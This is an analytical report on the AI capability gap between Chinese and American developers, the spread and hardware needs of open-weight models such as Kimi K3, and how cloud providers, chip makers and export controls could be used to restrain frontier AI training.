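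Low AI revenue constrains the startups more than it does ByteDance and Alibaba. Their AI revenue figures mostly cover sales of access to their models, and both have large businesses that can pay for AI research. But AI spending is also straining the big technology companies' finances. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarizes Rhodium Group's figures.

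The startups Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) through share sales and private funding in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion yuan from private investors in all of 2025. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion to $50 billion in the same eight months. This money could pay for far larger training runs than those used for their current models, if they can get the chips.

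### Is the gap closing?

Comparisons within a single measure all suggest that the gap at release narrowed during 2026. On the Progress Index, it fell from 3.1 months for Kimi K3 to 2.1 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In CAISI's tests, it fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2. On the ECI, even the longest estimate of the gap for Kimi K3 is about a month shorter than the gap for Kimi K2 Thinking.

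This is still only a handful of models over a few months, so it is weak evidence that the lag will stay short. DeepSeek-R1 was 4.3 months behind in January 2025, and many people thought China was about to catch up, but by November 2025 the best Chinese model was about seven months behind on the ECI. Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months also shows that the gap has narrowed and widened before.

Money is one reason to expect the gap to persist. Rhodium Group forecasts that Chinese AI investment will pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027, a rise of about 30%. Compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing three- to fourfold a year. That growth can't last forever, but it would have to slow a lot before China started to catch up in resources.

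However, Chinese developers have had far less computing power all along, and their models have still stayed within about a year of the frontier. Their revenue is also growing fast. Z.ai's annualized revenue rose about twentyfold between January and August 2026. 佘 adds that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation, which suggests that its progress didn't depend entirely on copying. This is only partial evidence, because Moonshot built the model on Kimi K3, which it had trained before the lull.

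The most reasonable estimate from this evidence is that the best Chinese developer was two to six months behind the American leaders at release in late 2026, and further behind in hacking. It was probably further behind the Americans' unreleased models too. If the American leaders had stopped in December, Moonshot or another Chinese developer would have needed at least a few months to match their public models, and perhaps considerably longer if Chinese progress slowed without American models to learn from.

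## How many actors hold strong AI capability once model weights are published?

Several of the leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models. As a result, many more organizations hold a strong model than could train one. By late 2026, about three developers had published the weights of models that were within roughly six months of the frontier when released. Probably thousands of organizations had the money and skill to run those models on hardware they controlled, and almost anyone with an internet connection could use them on somebody else's servers.

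### What the holder of a downloaded model can do

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes what users gain by downloading a model's weights, the large files that contain its parameters. They can run the model without sending any data to its developer, and pay only for the computing. They can train it further for a particular job. They can also keep using the same version for as long as they like, whereas the developer of a closed model can change or retire it at any time.

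Holders can also remove the safeguards. Developers of closed models rely on monitoring, filters and bans, which all require control over the servers. The main safeguard left in a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests, which AISI says is often easy to reverse with the weights. Refusals barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models.

Anyone who has the weights can also offer the model to others as a service. Some licenses restrict this or forbid commercial use, but they only deter people who worry about violating them.

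Having a model's weights doesn't enable someone to train the next frontier model, because weights are the result of training and developers usually don't disclose how they did it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

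The difference in hardware is just as large. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, while a single server can run one of the largest open-weight models. Published weights still give a well-funded developer a head start. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, and another company with enough chips could have tried the same with the published K3 weights.

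### How much hardware does a large model need?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on a Dell site for choosing servers. Moonshot published the model in a format that uses about four bits, or half a byte, for each parameter. The weights should therefore take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The real files are a little bigger. A copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face has 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each, or 1.6 terabytes in total. Part of the difference comes from the MXFP4 format, which stores an extra scaling number for every 32 parameters. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

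To run at a useful speed, the model needs nearly all of this in fast memory. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. SemiAnalysis lists 896 specialized blocks, or experts, of which only 16 process any given token, along with two that process every token. Using so few experts per token greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory, because the next token may need a different 16.

A good laptop has perhaps 32 gigabytes of memory, a fiftieth of what K3 requires. Dell lists its XE9780 server with eight Nvidia B300 chips as compatible with the model. The chips have more than two terabytes of memory in total, which leaves some room for the text that users send. The weights alone would fill 21 older H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, so an operator would need to link three eight-chip servers.

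OpenAI's cloud bill gives a rough idea of what renting such a server costs. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion in 2025 on a fleet that averaged perhaps a million H100e over the year, or a little under $2 per H100e per hour. A server with eight B300s equals about 18 H100e, so at that rate it would cost about $35 an hour, or $300,000 a year. OpenAI buys in bulk on long contracts, so a small customer renting for a few days might pay more, perhaps $50 to $100 an hour. A small company, a university department or a criminal group could still afford that.

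Most users don't need to rent a server, because hosting companies charge by the token. AISI calculated what it costs to process 100 million tokens, the limit for one attempt at its simulated attack on a company network. At the developers' advertised prices, the cost was about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The hardware barrier also falls over time as smaller models improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Epoch AI's later data fits this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, is the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, it scored 144.9 on the ECI, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), which came out 12 and 10 months before it. At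 four bits per parameter, a model of that size needs about 18 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a high-end gaming card.

If the pattern holds, models as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro will run on a single consumer graphics card by about September 2027, a year after Claude Fable 5.1 first reached that level. But a small model with a good average score can still store fewer facts than a large one, so it may not match the older frontier model at everything.

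### Counting developers, hosts and users

Many companies publish weights, but few of their models are close to the frontier. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers releases from early 2026 by MiniMax, Alibaba, Ant Group, Cohere, Sarvam and Arcee AI. In the second half of 2026 or just before it, only Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon released open-weight models that measured about six months or less behind the frontier at the time. With a cutoff of a year, DeepSeek and Alibaba also qualify.

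Nobody has a census of the organizations that could host a model as large as Kimi K3. Fireworks, Chutes, Parasail and DeepInfra appear in Epoch AI's test records as companies that run other developers' models, and there are many more. Any organization with a few hundred thousand dollars a year and engineers who know how to run large models could host one, so the number of potential hosts is much larger. Hardware is not scarce enough to keep that number small. Organizations other than the five developers with the most computing power held roughly 10 million H100e at the end of 2025, and one K3 server uses about 18.

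| Group | Rough number in late 2026 | How someone could restrict them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publishing weights within about six months of the frontier | 3 | Persuade or require them not to publish the next model |
| Organizations able to host the largest open-weight models | Probably thousands | Restrict their access to chips or rented servers |
| People able to use those models | Almost anyone online | Get hosts to monitor and ban users |

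Hosts can monitor requests and refuse service, though a customer they ban can try another host. A user with a private copy doesn't depend on any host. The number of organizations that can run the model themselves therefore matters more for serious misuse than the number of ordinary users, at least until equally capable models can run on cheaper hardware.

### How far behind are the published models?

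Estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models range from three to ten months. For hacking, the latest comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which is based on a version of Epoch AI's capability index that covers only cybersecurity. The main estimates are:

| Source | Date | Lag | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months | General ability, averaged since January 2023 |
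| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months | General ability, averaged since January 2026 |
| An analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | When open and closed models first passed the same scores |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | 3 months for the best open-weight model, 6 for the best American one | General ability on one day |

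Epoch AI's estimates of the lag are low partly because they treat near-ties as ties. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4, despite scoring 125 to GPT-4's 126, because the difference was within the margin of error. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

For the May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI recalculated every model's score many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule includes models that only might have caught up, so noisier scores produce a shorter lag. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

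The stricter figure fits the score gap better. On average, the best open-weight model was 8 ECI points behind, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones on private benchmarks than on public ones. The analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model passed each of a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. The recent lag was 4–6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on the eight private ones, probably because developers of open-weight models train more heavily for public tests. Epoch AI says this may also make its own estimate too low.

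The private tests may also exaggerate the lag somewhat. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models on outside hosts instead of sending the questions to the developers. If a host runs a model slightly badly, the model scores lower than it should. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private benchmark, which could have helped closed models reach the thresholds earlier. These problems could explain some of the difference between public and private tests, but probably not all of it.

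The two hacking estimates are closer than they look. AISI measured the lag on the day a model came out, whereas Epoch AI appears to have measured it from October, since Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare "today's best" open-weight model with closed models from 6–7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag on release would have been about four or five months, which is within AISI's range.

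AISI's own range comes from two types of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 narrow hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them, and because a model can fail them through poor planning as well as a lack of hacking skill. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6–10 months in its tests of models released between January and September 2025. By the mid-2026 tests, open-weight models had not yet matched the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April.

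Raschka's three-month figure is the 93-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon had published it only two days earlier. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the best *new* open-weight models would lag by about six months instead of three, though everyone would still have the Chinese models already published.

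Even for a single open-weight model, the estimated lag behind closed models can depend heavily on the measure used. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Epoch AI rated it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, while Raschka puts it 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averaged four tests and found that no open-weight model matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, until DeepSeek V3 came out that December.

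The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is also mixed. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. In its data, task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the lag should shrink if those rates continue. Neither trend is based on many open-weight models.

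In late 2026, the best models with published weights were probably three to seven months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap was probably nearer seven months for hacking and for work unlike the public tests. None of the estimates includes the stronger models that developers keep private.

### Why nobody can undo a release

AISI points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to improve its safeguards, restrict access or withdraw it, because people can copy the files, share them and run them where nobody can monitor them. The full weights of Kimi K3, for example, fit on a two-terabyte drive.

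Suppose a government ordered Moonshot to stop distributing Kimi K3. Moonshot could delete its download page and stop work on the next version, and large hosting companies might agree to drop the model. That would make K3 less convenient to use and probably stop many casual users. But anyone who had already saved a copy and could get a server could still run it.

The correction therefore has to come before publication, and there isn't much time. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and the interval for K3.1 Pro was about the same. In that time, customers could use the models online, but Moonshot could still decide not to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their hacking tests of K3 on July 23, which would have given Moonshot four days before the release to respond to any alarming findings.

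A later correction can stop progress in the most advanced freely available models, but it can't make the models already released less capable. If every developer had stopped work in December 2026, anyone with a suitable server could still have run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Released models can also become more capable as users train them further or give them better tools. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

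After a release, people can still protect the likely targets. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. But fixes take time to reach users. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack Firefox from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai could not have stopped someone from doing this with a private copy.

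### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when it suffered a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change tactics in a week, faster than defenders such as hospitals can adapt.

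Outside researchers also benefit from published weights, because some safety research requires direct access to them. AISI says this includes work by one of its teams. If developers published no strong models, much of this research could be done only inside the leading companies or with their permission.

Some people also doubt that open-weight models have done much harm. In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached similar hacking ability, and a month after its release there was little public evidence of major damage. Lambert expected more attacks, but no sudden jump in danger.

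"Black October" then brought a wave of serious software vulnerabilities and reported hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it and gives more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

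The events of October don't settle the argument. Defenders also use AI to find vulnerabilities, so disclosures can rise because defenders are doing their job, and Lambert doesn't show that open-weight models caused the attacks. The case for openness is also stronger for hacking than for some other dangers, such as a new pathogen. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but society can't respond to those dangers nearly as quickly.

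Another argument for tolerating open weights is that few developers publish near-frontier models, but this offers little protection if they continue, because a single release gives the model to everyone. The small number does make prevention easier, since three or so companies could agree to hold back their most dangerous models and keep publishing weaker ones. Alibaba and Meta already make such choices. Both have published the weights of some models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max and Muse Spark as available only through the companies' own services.

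### Removing dangerous abilities before release

A developer can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and security tasks in the practice exercises. Moonshot removed both for the version it published and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

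Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The published version still solved 81.0% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removals, so its failure rate was twice as high. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that the published version was also better at these tasks than Kimi K3. Moonshot ran the test itself, so the comparison between the two versions is more informative than either score.

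The small effect suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from its programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful. Leaving out training data should still be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because a user has to teach the model the missing skills instead of unlocking them. But security material is widely available, and someone with enough computing power could use it to restore at least part of the hacking ability Moonshot removed.

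Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. It says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule sets no fixed limit, so Moonshot can publish a better hacking model each time a closed developer releases one. If the closed developers stopped improving, it would require Moonshot to keep its open-weight models below their level. That would prevent followers from irreversibly releasing a more dangerous model during a pause, but only if every other developer able to do so adopted a similar rule and kept to it.

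## Could cloud providers and chip makers be corrected instead of developers?

A developer that refuses to stop a dangerous project still needs chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic also need other companies' data centers. Correcting cloud providers and chip makers could therefore prevent some dangerous training even without the developers' cooperation. It would work best for restraining developers that rent their hardware and for slowing the growth of computing power. It would be much less effective against developers whose parent companies own their data centers, and would do almost nothing to restrain people who already have a strong model's weights.

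### How many firms are there at each step?

Several companies must contribute before anyone can train a model on a new chip. The Dutch firm ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make processors that Nvidia and others design. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor, and TSMC joins the two in a process called CoWoS packaging. Manufacturers then build the finished chips into servers, which data-center owners install.

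Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names the main firms at each step, and other Epoch AI estimates give most of the shares:

| Step | Main firms | Largest firm's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning AI chips | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle and dozens of smaller owners | Google, about 25% | At most 9 |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia, over 66% of computing capacity | About 2 |
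| Making advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% | At most 1.2 |
| Making HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | No estimate | About 3 at most |
| Making EUV machines | ASML | 100% | 1 |

The effective numbers are rough calculations from these shares. Google owned about 25% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the other four hyperscalers together owned 46%. If those four had equal shares and every other owner had a tiny one, the concentration index would be 0.25² + 4 × 0.115², or about 0.115. The inverse, 8.7, is the effective number of owners. By the same measure, there were perhaps 20 or 30 users of AI computing power. Ownership is therefore much more concentrated than use, and chip making is more concentrated still.

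Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. In an earlier newsletter, Epoch AI put the share at "about two-thirds", up from around 60%. The difference probably comes from a mistake, fixed on April 15, 2026, in which its researchers counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other" and so added about 1 million H100e to the world total. The five companies have 14.2 million H100e, which is 71% of the corrected total of 20 million but 68% of 21 million, the total with the double count.

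The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. Nvidia told investors that its five biggest cloud and hyperscale customers accounted for slightly over 50% of its data-center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and that other customers had led the growth. From this and earlier statements, Epoch AI infers that the top five customers' share of Nvidia's sales fell that quarter. But Google and Amazon also use chips they design themselves, which don't appear in Nvidia's sales. Google's TPUs alone came to almost 4 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

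Most of the remaining 29% probably belongs to smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave probably owned more computing power than xAI at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

### Who rents from whom?

A cloud provider can cut off only the developers that depend on it:

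| Developer | Main owners of its hardware | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Google, Amazon |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google | CoreWeave, SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Google | SpaceX, from October 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Minor |

OpenAI and Anthropic used about 48% of the five developers' combined computing power at the end of 2025. Most of the other 52% belonged to the developers' parent companies, so there was no separate cloud provider to correct.

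Even OpenAI and Anthropic don't depend on any one provider. An Amazon campus in Indiana held about 40% of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. If Amazon had closed it, Anthropic would still have had about 720,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's whole fleet. Anthropic has since added suppliers, including SpaceX.

Renting may also become less common. Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026, and both companies have reportedly considered investing in their own computing power. A cloud provider can't cut off a developer's access to chips the developer owns by ending a contract, though the developer still has to buy new chips from another company.

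### What could each company do?

Much of the current thinking about controlling AI through hardware comes from two 2024 papers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, because they are physical objects that people can count and withhold, and because few firms make them. A Lawfare article on the same idea describes three ways governments could use such controls: to find out who is building large AI systems, to direct computing power toward better purposes, and to enforce rules.

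*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and enforce the rules against those who break them.

Suppose an unfamiliar company asks to rent 30,000 H100s for 100 days. The provider would first check who owns the company and where it is based, as banks do with new customers. It could then use its billing records, without reading the customer's code or data, to work out the largest training run the chips could complete in that time, about 10²⁶ FLOP. If that exceeds a legal threshold, the provider could report the contract to a regulator and withhold the chips until the regulator approves. It could also switch them off later if the customer broke the rules.

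This system has some gaps. The customer could hide the job's size by splitting it among four providers, unless they all reported to the same regulator. Billing records also don't show whether chips are training a model or answering users' questions, though network traffic and power use may give some clues. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, if Anthropic's statement about their training compute is right. A regulator would learn more from a developer's total computing power than from its individual training runs.

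Checking customers' identities would help most with little-known developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are already well known, so for them the important powers are inspecting what they run and refusing to supply them.

Chip makers have less control after a sale. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, note that a government can decide where a chip goes first but can't directly control who gets it next, whereas a cloud provider can keep restricting access by location. A chip maker can still refuse suspicious buyers and check that large orders arrive, and Nvidia already does some of this. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), one broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation in person. Nvidia also counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company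 that had imported at least 136,000.

TSMC and the memory makers can refuse to supply a chip designer. American export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, so Huawei had to develop a separate manufacturing chain. But Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip that found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both.

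### Which of these powers exist in law?

The US government has strong legal powers over chip exports, but much weaker ones over renting chips out. The Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the United States and several allies also control exports of chipmaking equipment. According to the think tank IFP, officials must refuse an export license if Chinese orders would take chips away from American customers. How strictly officials use these powers depends on the administration in office. In March 2026, Nvidia said it would resume making its H200 chip for China after getting regulatory approval.

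The Commerce Department doesn't treat cloud services as exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip can therefore usually rent the same chip in another country, as long as it isn't under sanctions and doesn't use the chip for a prohibited purpose. Congress has been considering several bills to fill this and other gaps:

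| Bill | What it would do | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department require licenses for foreign adversaries' use of controlled chips through the cloud | The House passed it 369–22 in January |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks on advanced chips and reports of possible diversion | A House committee approved it in March |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Reward people who report illegal exports | The Senate passed it in May |

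Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act in December 2025, according to McCormick's office (2025). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that their bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July 2026. The research group IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

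The House committee approved the Chip Security Act a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, the bill looked likely to go into the Senate's annual defense bill, along with two others on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), but the full Senate still had to act.

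None of these bills would make Microsoft report or refuse a dangerous training run by OpenAI. They are meant to keep chips away from China and other adversaries, not to make American developers safer. Heim and Egan built their proposal for identity checks on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A provider could still act alone by declining to renew a contract, but it would lose revenue with no assurance that its competitors would refuse the same customer.

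### Can providers police themselves and their partners?

Google owns more AI computing power than anyone else, owns DeepMind, a leading developer, and is one of Anthropic's main suppliers. If Google had to enforce a limit on training, it would have a reason to be lenient with DeepMind and strict with Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX have similar conflicts, because they also develop models and rent chips to other developers.

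Many providers also have a financial interest in their customers' success. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The cloud companies take a share of the revenue when they sell these developers' models through their services. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from such sales, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX would lose $1.25 billion a month in rent if it cut Anthropic off.

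Regulators could deal with much of this by asking providers only for records and making the decisions themselves. Reporting a large contract costs a provider far less than refusing one, and regulators can compare the reports with chip makers' sales figures. Google would still have a conflict over its own training, because it would be reporting on itself. Inspectors would have to visit its data centers, which amounts to regulating Google as a developer.

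Moving further up the supply chain doesn't help much with Google either. Google designs its own TPUs, so Nvidia couldn't stop it. TSMC could, since it makes nearly all advanced AI chips. But it can't tell which TPUs will go to DeepMind and which to a cloud customer, so it would have to cut off both.

### Chips already in use

Stopping chip sales doesn't affect chips that people already have. Epoch AI looked at leading AI chips since Nvidia's V100 and found that a typical design was still used for frontier training 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Chips can do other work for longer, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running.

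The existing stock of chips is also far larger than training one model requires. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could in theory support more than 130 simultaneous 100-day training runs the size of Grok 4's.

A ban on chip sales would still greatly slow the growth of developers' computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all the major chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. If sales had stopped at the start of 2026, the world would have ended the year with less than half the computing power otherwise expected. A ban could delay models that need much larger experiments or training runs, but not a dangerous model that developers can train on existing chips.

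Cloud providers don't have this problem with the chips they own, because they can switch off a customer's access to old chips as easily as to new ones. Sales controls, which limit how much computing power exists, therefore work best together with cloud controls, which limit who can use it.

### China's own chips and smuggled ones

China is trying to build a supply chain that other countries can't cut off, but it isn't close. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce about 880,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. American and allied controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, and the country's memory makers are only beginning to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By Epoch AI's estimate, about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output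 could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

These percentages are a good measure of whether China could match American computing power, but they understate what it could do with its own chips. In theory, 880,000 H100e is enough for six simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. Huawei's less mature software would reduce the number of runs, and many of the chips are better suited to running models than to training them. Even so, chip export controls could leave Chinese developers with far less computing power and still not prevent them from training a dangerous model.

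Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100 equivalents (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The estimate combines evidence on chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains with evidence on sellers in China's gray market. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI had to guess. It used about 25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%.

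Trade records are consistent with this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

In many known sales, companies ordered only 200 or 300 chips at a time. Chips scattered among many buyers are much less useful for a frontier training run than the same number in one data center. But the Super Micro case allegedly involved $2.5 billion of chips, or about 140,000 H100 equivalents. If most of those reached a single developer, that developer could train a model with far more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

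Large-scale smuggling supplies only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and location checks and rewards for whistleblowers would make it harder. Renting chips abroad may become a more important loophole, since it is mostly legal and doesn't require moving hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power unless it requires identity checks on customers.

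### Models that people can already download

Hardware controls are weakest against models with published weights. A server that can run Kimi K3 has the computing power of about 18 H100s, less than a millionth of the world's supply. No chip maker could find every buyer of such a server, and a cloud provider looking for large training runs would not notice one.

Besides policing the models they host, cloud providers could help counter large-scale misuse. An attacker who wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once needs a lot of chips, which makes the attack easier to notice and stop.

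### Are fewer firms easier to correct?

The number of firms matters, but so does whether a customer can replace one with another. ASML has no replacement, so its refusal alone would stop sales of new EUV machines. A cloud provider's refusal has much less effect if the customer can go to a competitor. Owners other than the five hyperscalers had about 5.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough in theory for nearly 40 training runs the size of Grok 4's. To be effective, a refusal by cloud providers therefore has to cover dozens of companies.

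Speed favors the cloud:

| Who acts | What stops | Time before computing power is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | One customer's access | Hours or days |
| Chip designer | Sales to chosen buyers | About 3 months |
| TSMC, by ending packaging | New AI chips | About 5 months |
| TSMC, by ending processor production | New AI chips | About 7 months |
| ASML | Expansion of the most advanced chip factories | Probably years |

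The middle three times follow from the production schedule. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes a chip's processor about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Installation often takes about three more months. The ASML estimate is longer because factories could keep using the machines they have.

Firms further up the chain also find it harder to stop AI without stopping other things. The four largest AI chip designers outside China used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor production in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and ordinary computers, so TSMC would have to refuse particular designs instead of closing its factories. Packaging and memory are better targets, because the same four companies used over 90% of the world's HBM and most of its CoWoS capacity. (Epoch AI's estimates for CoWoS vary. It gives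 over 90% in one analysis, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* says 80–85% after TSMC expanded its capacity.)

Controls that take months to agree on also give buyers time to prepare. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of HBM going to buyers other than the four big chip designers rose to about 38%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that this matches reports that Chinese companies stockpiled memory before American export controls took effect.

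The number of governments may matter more than the number of firms. All five hyperscalers are American, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Congress could therefore require the operators of most of the world's AI data centers to identify customers, report large projects and cut off a developer when a regulator orders it. Controlling TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers requires at least some cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States has already obtained much of this cooperation, but for the narrower purpose of limiting China.

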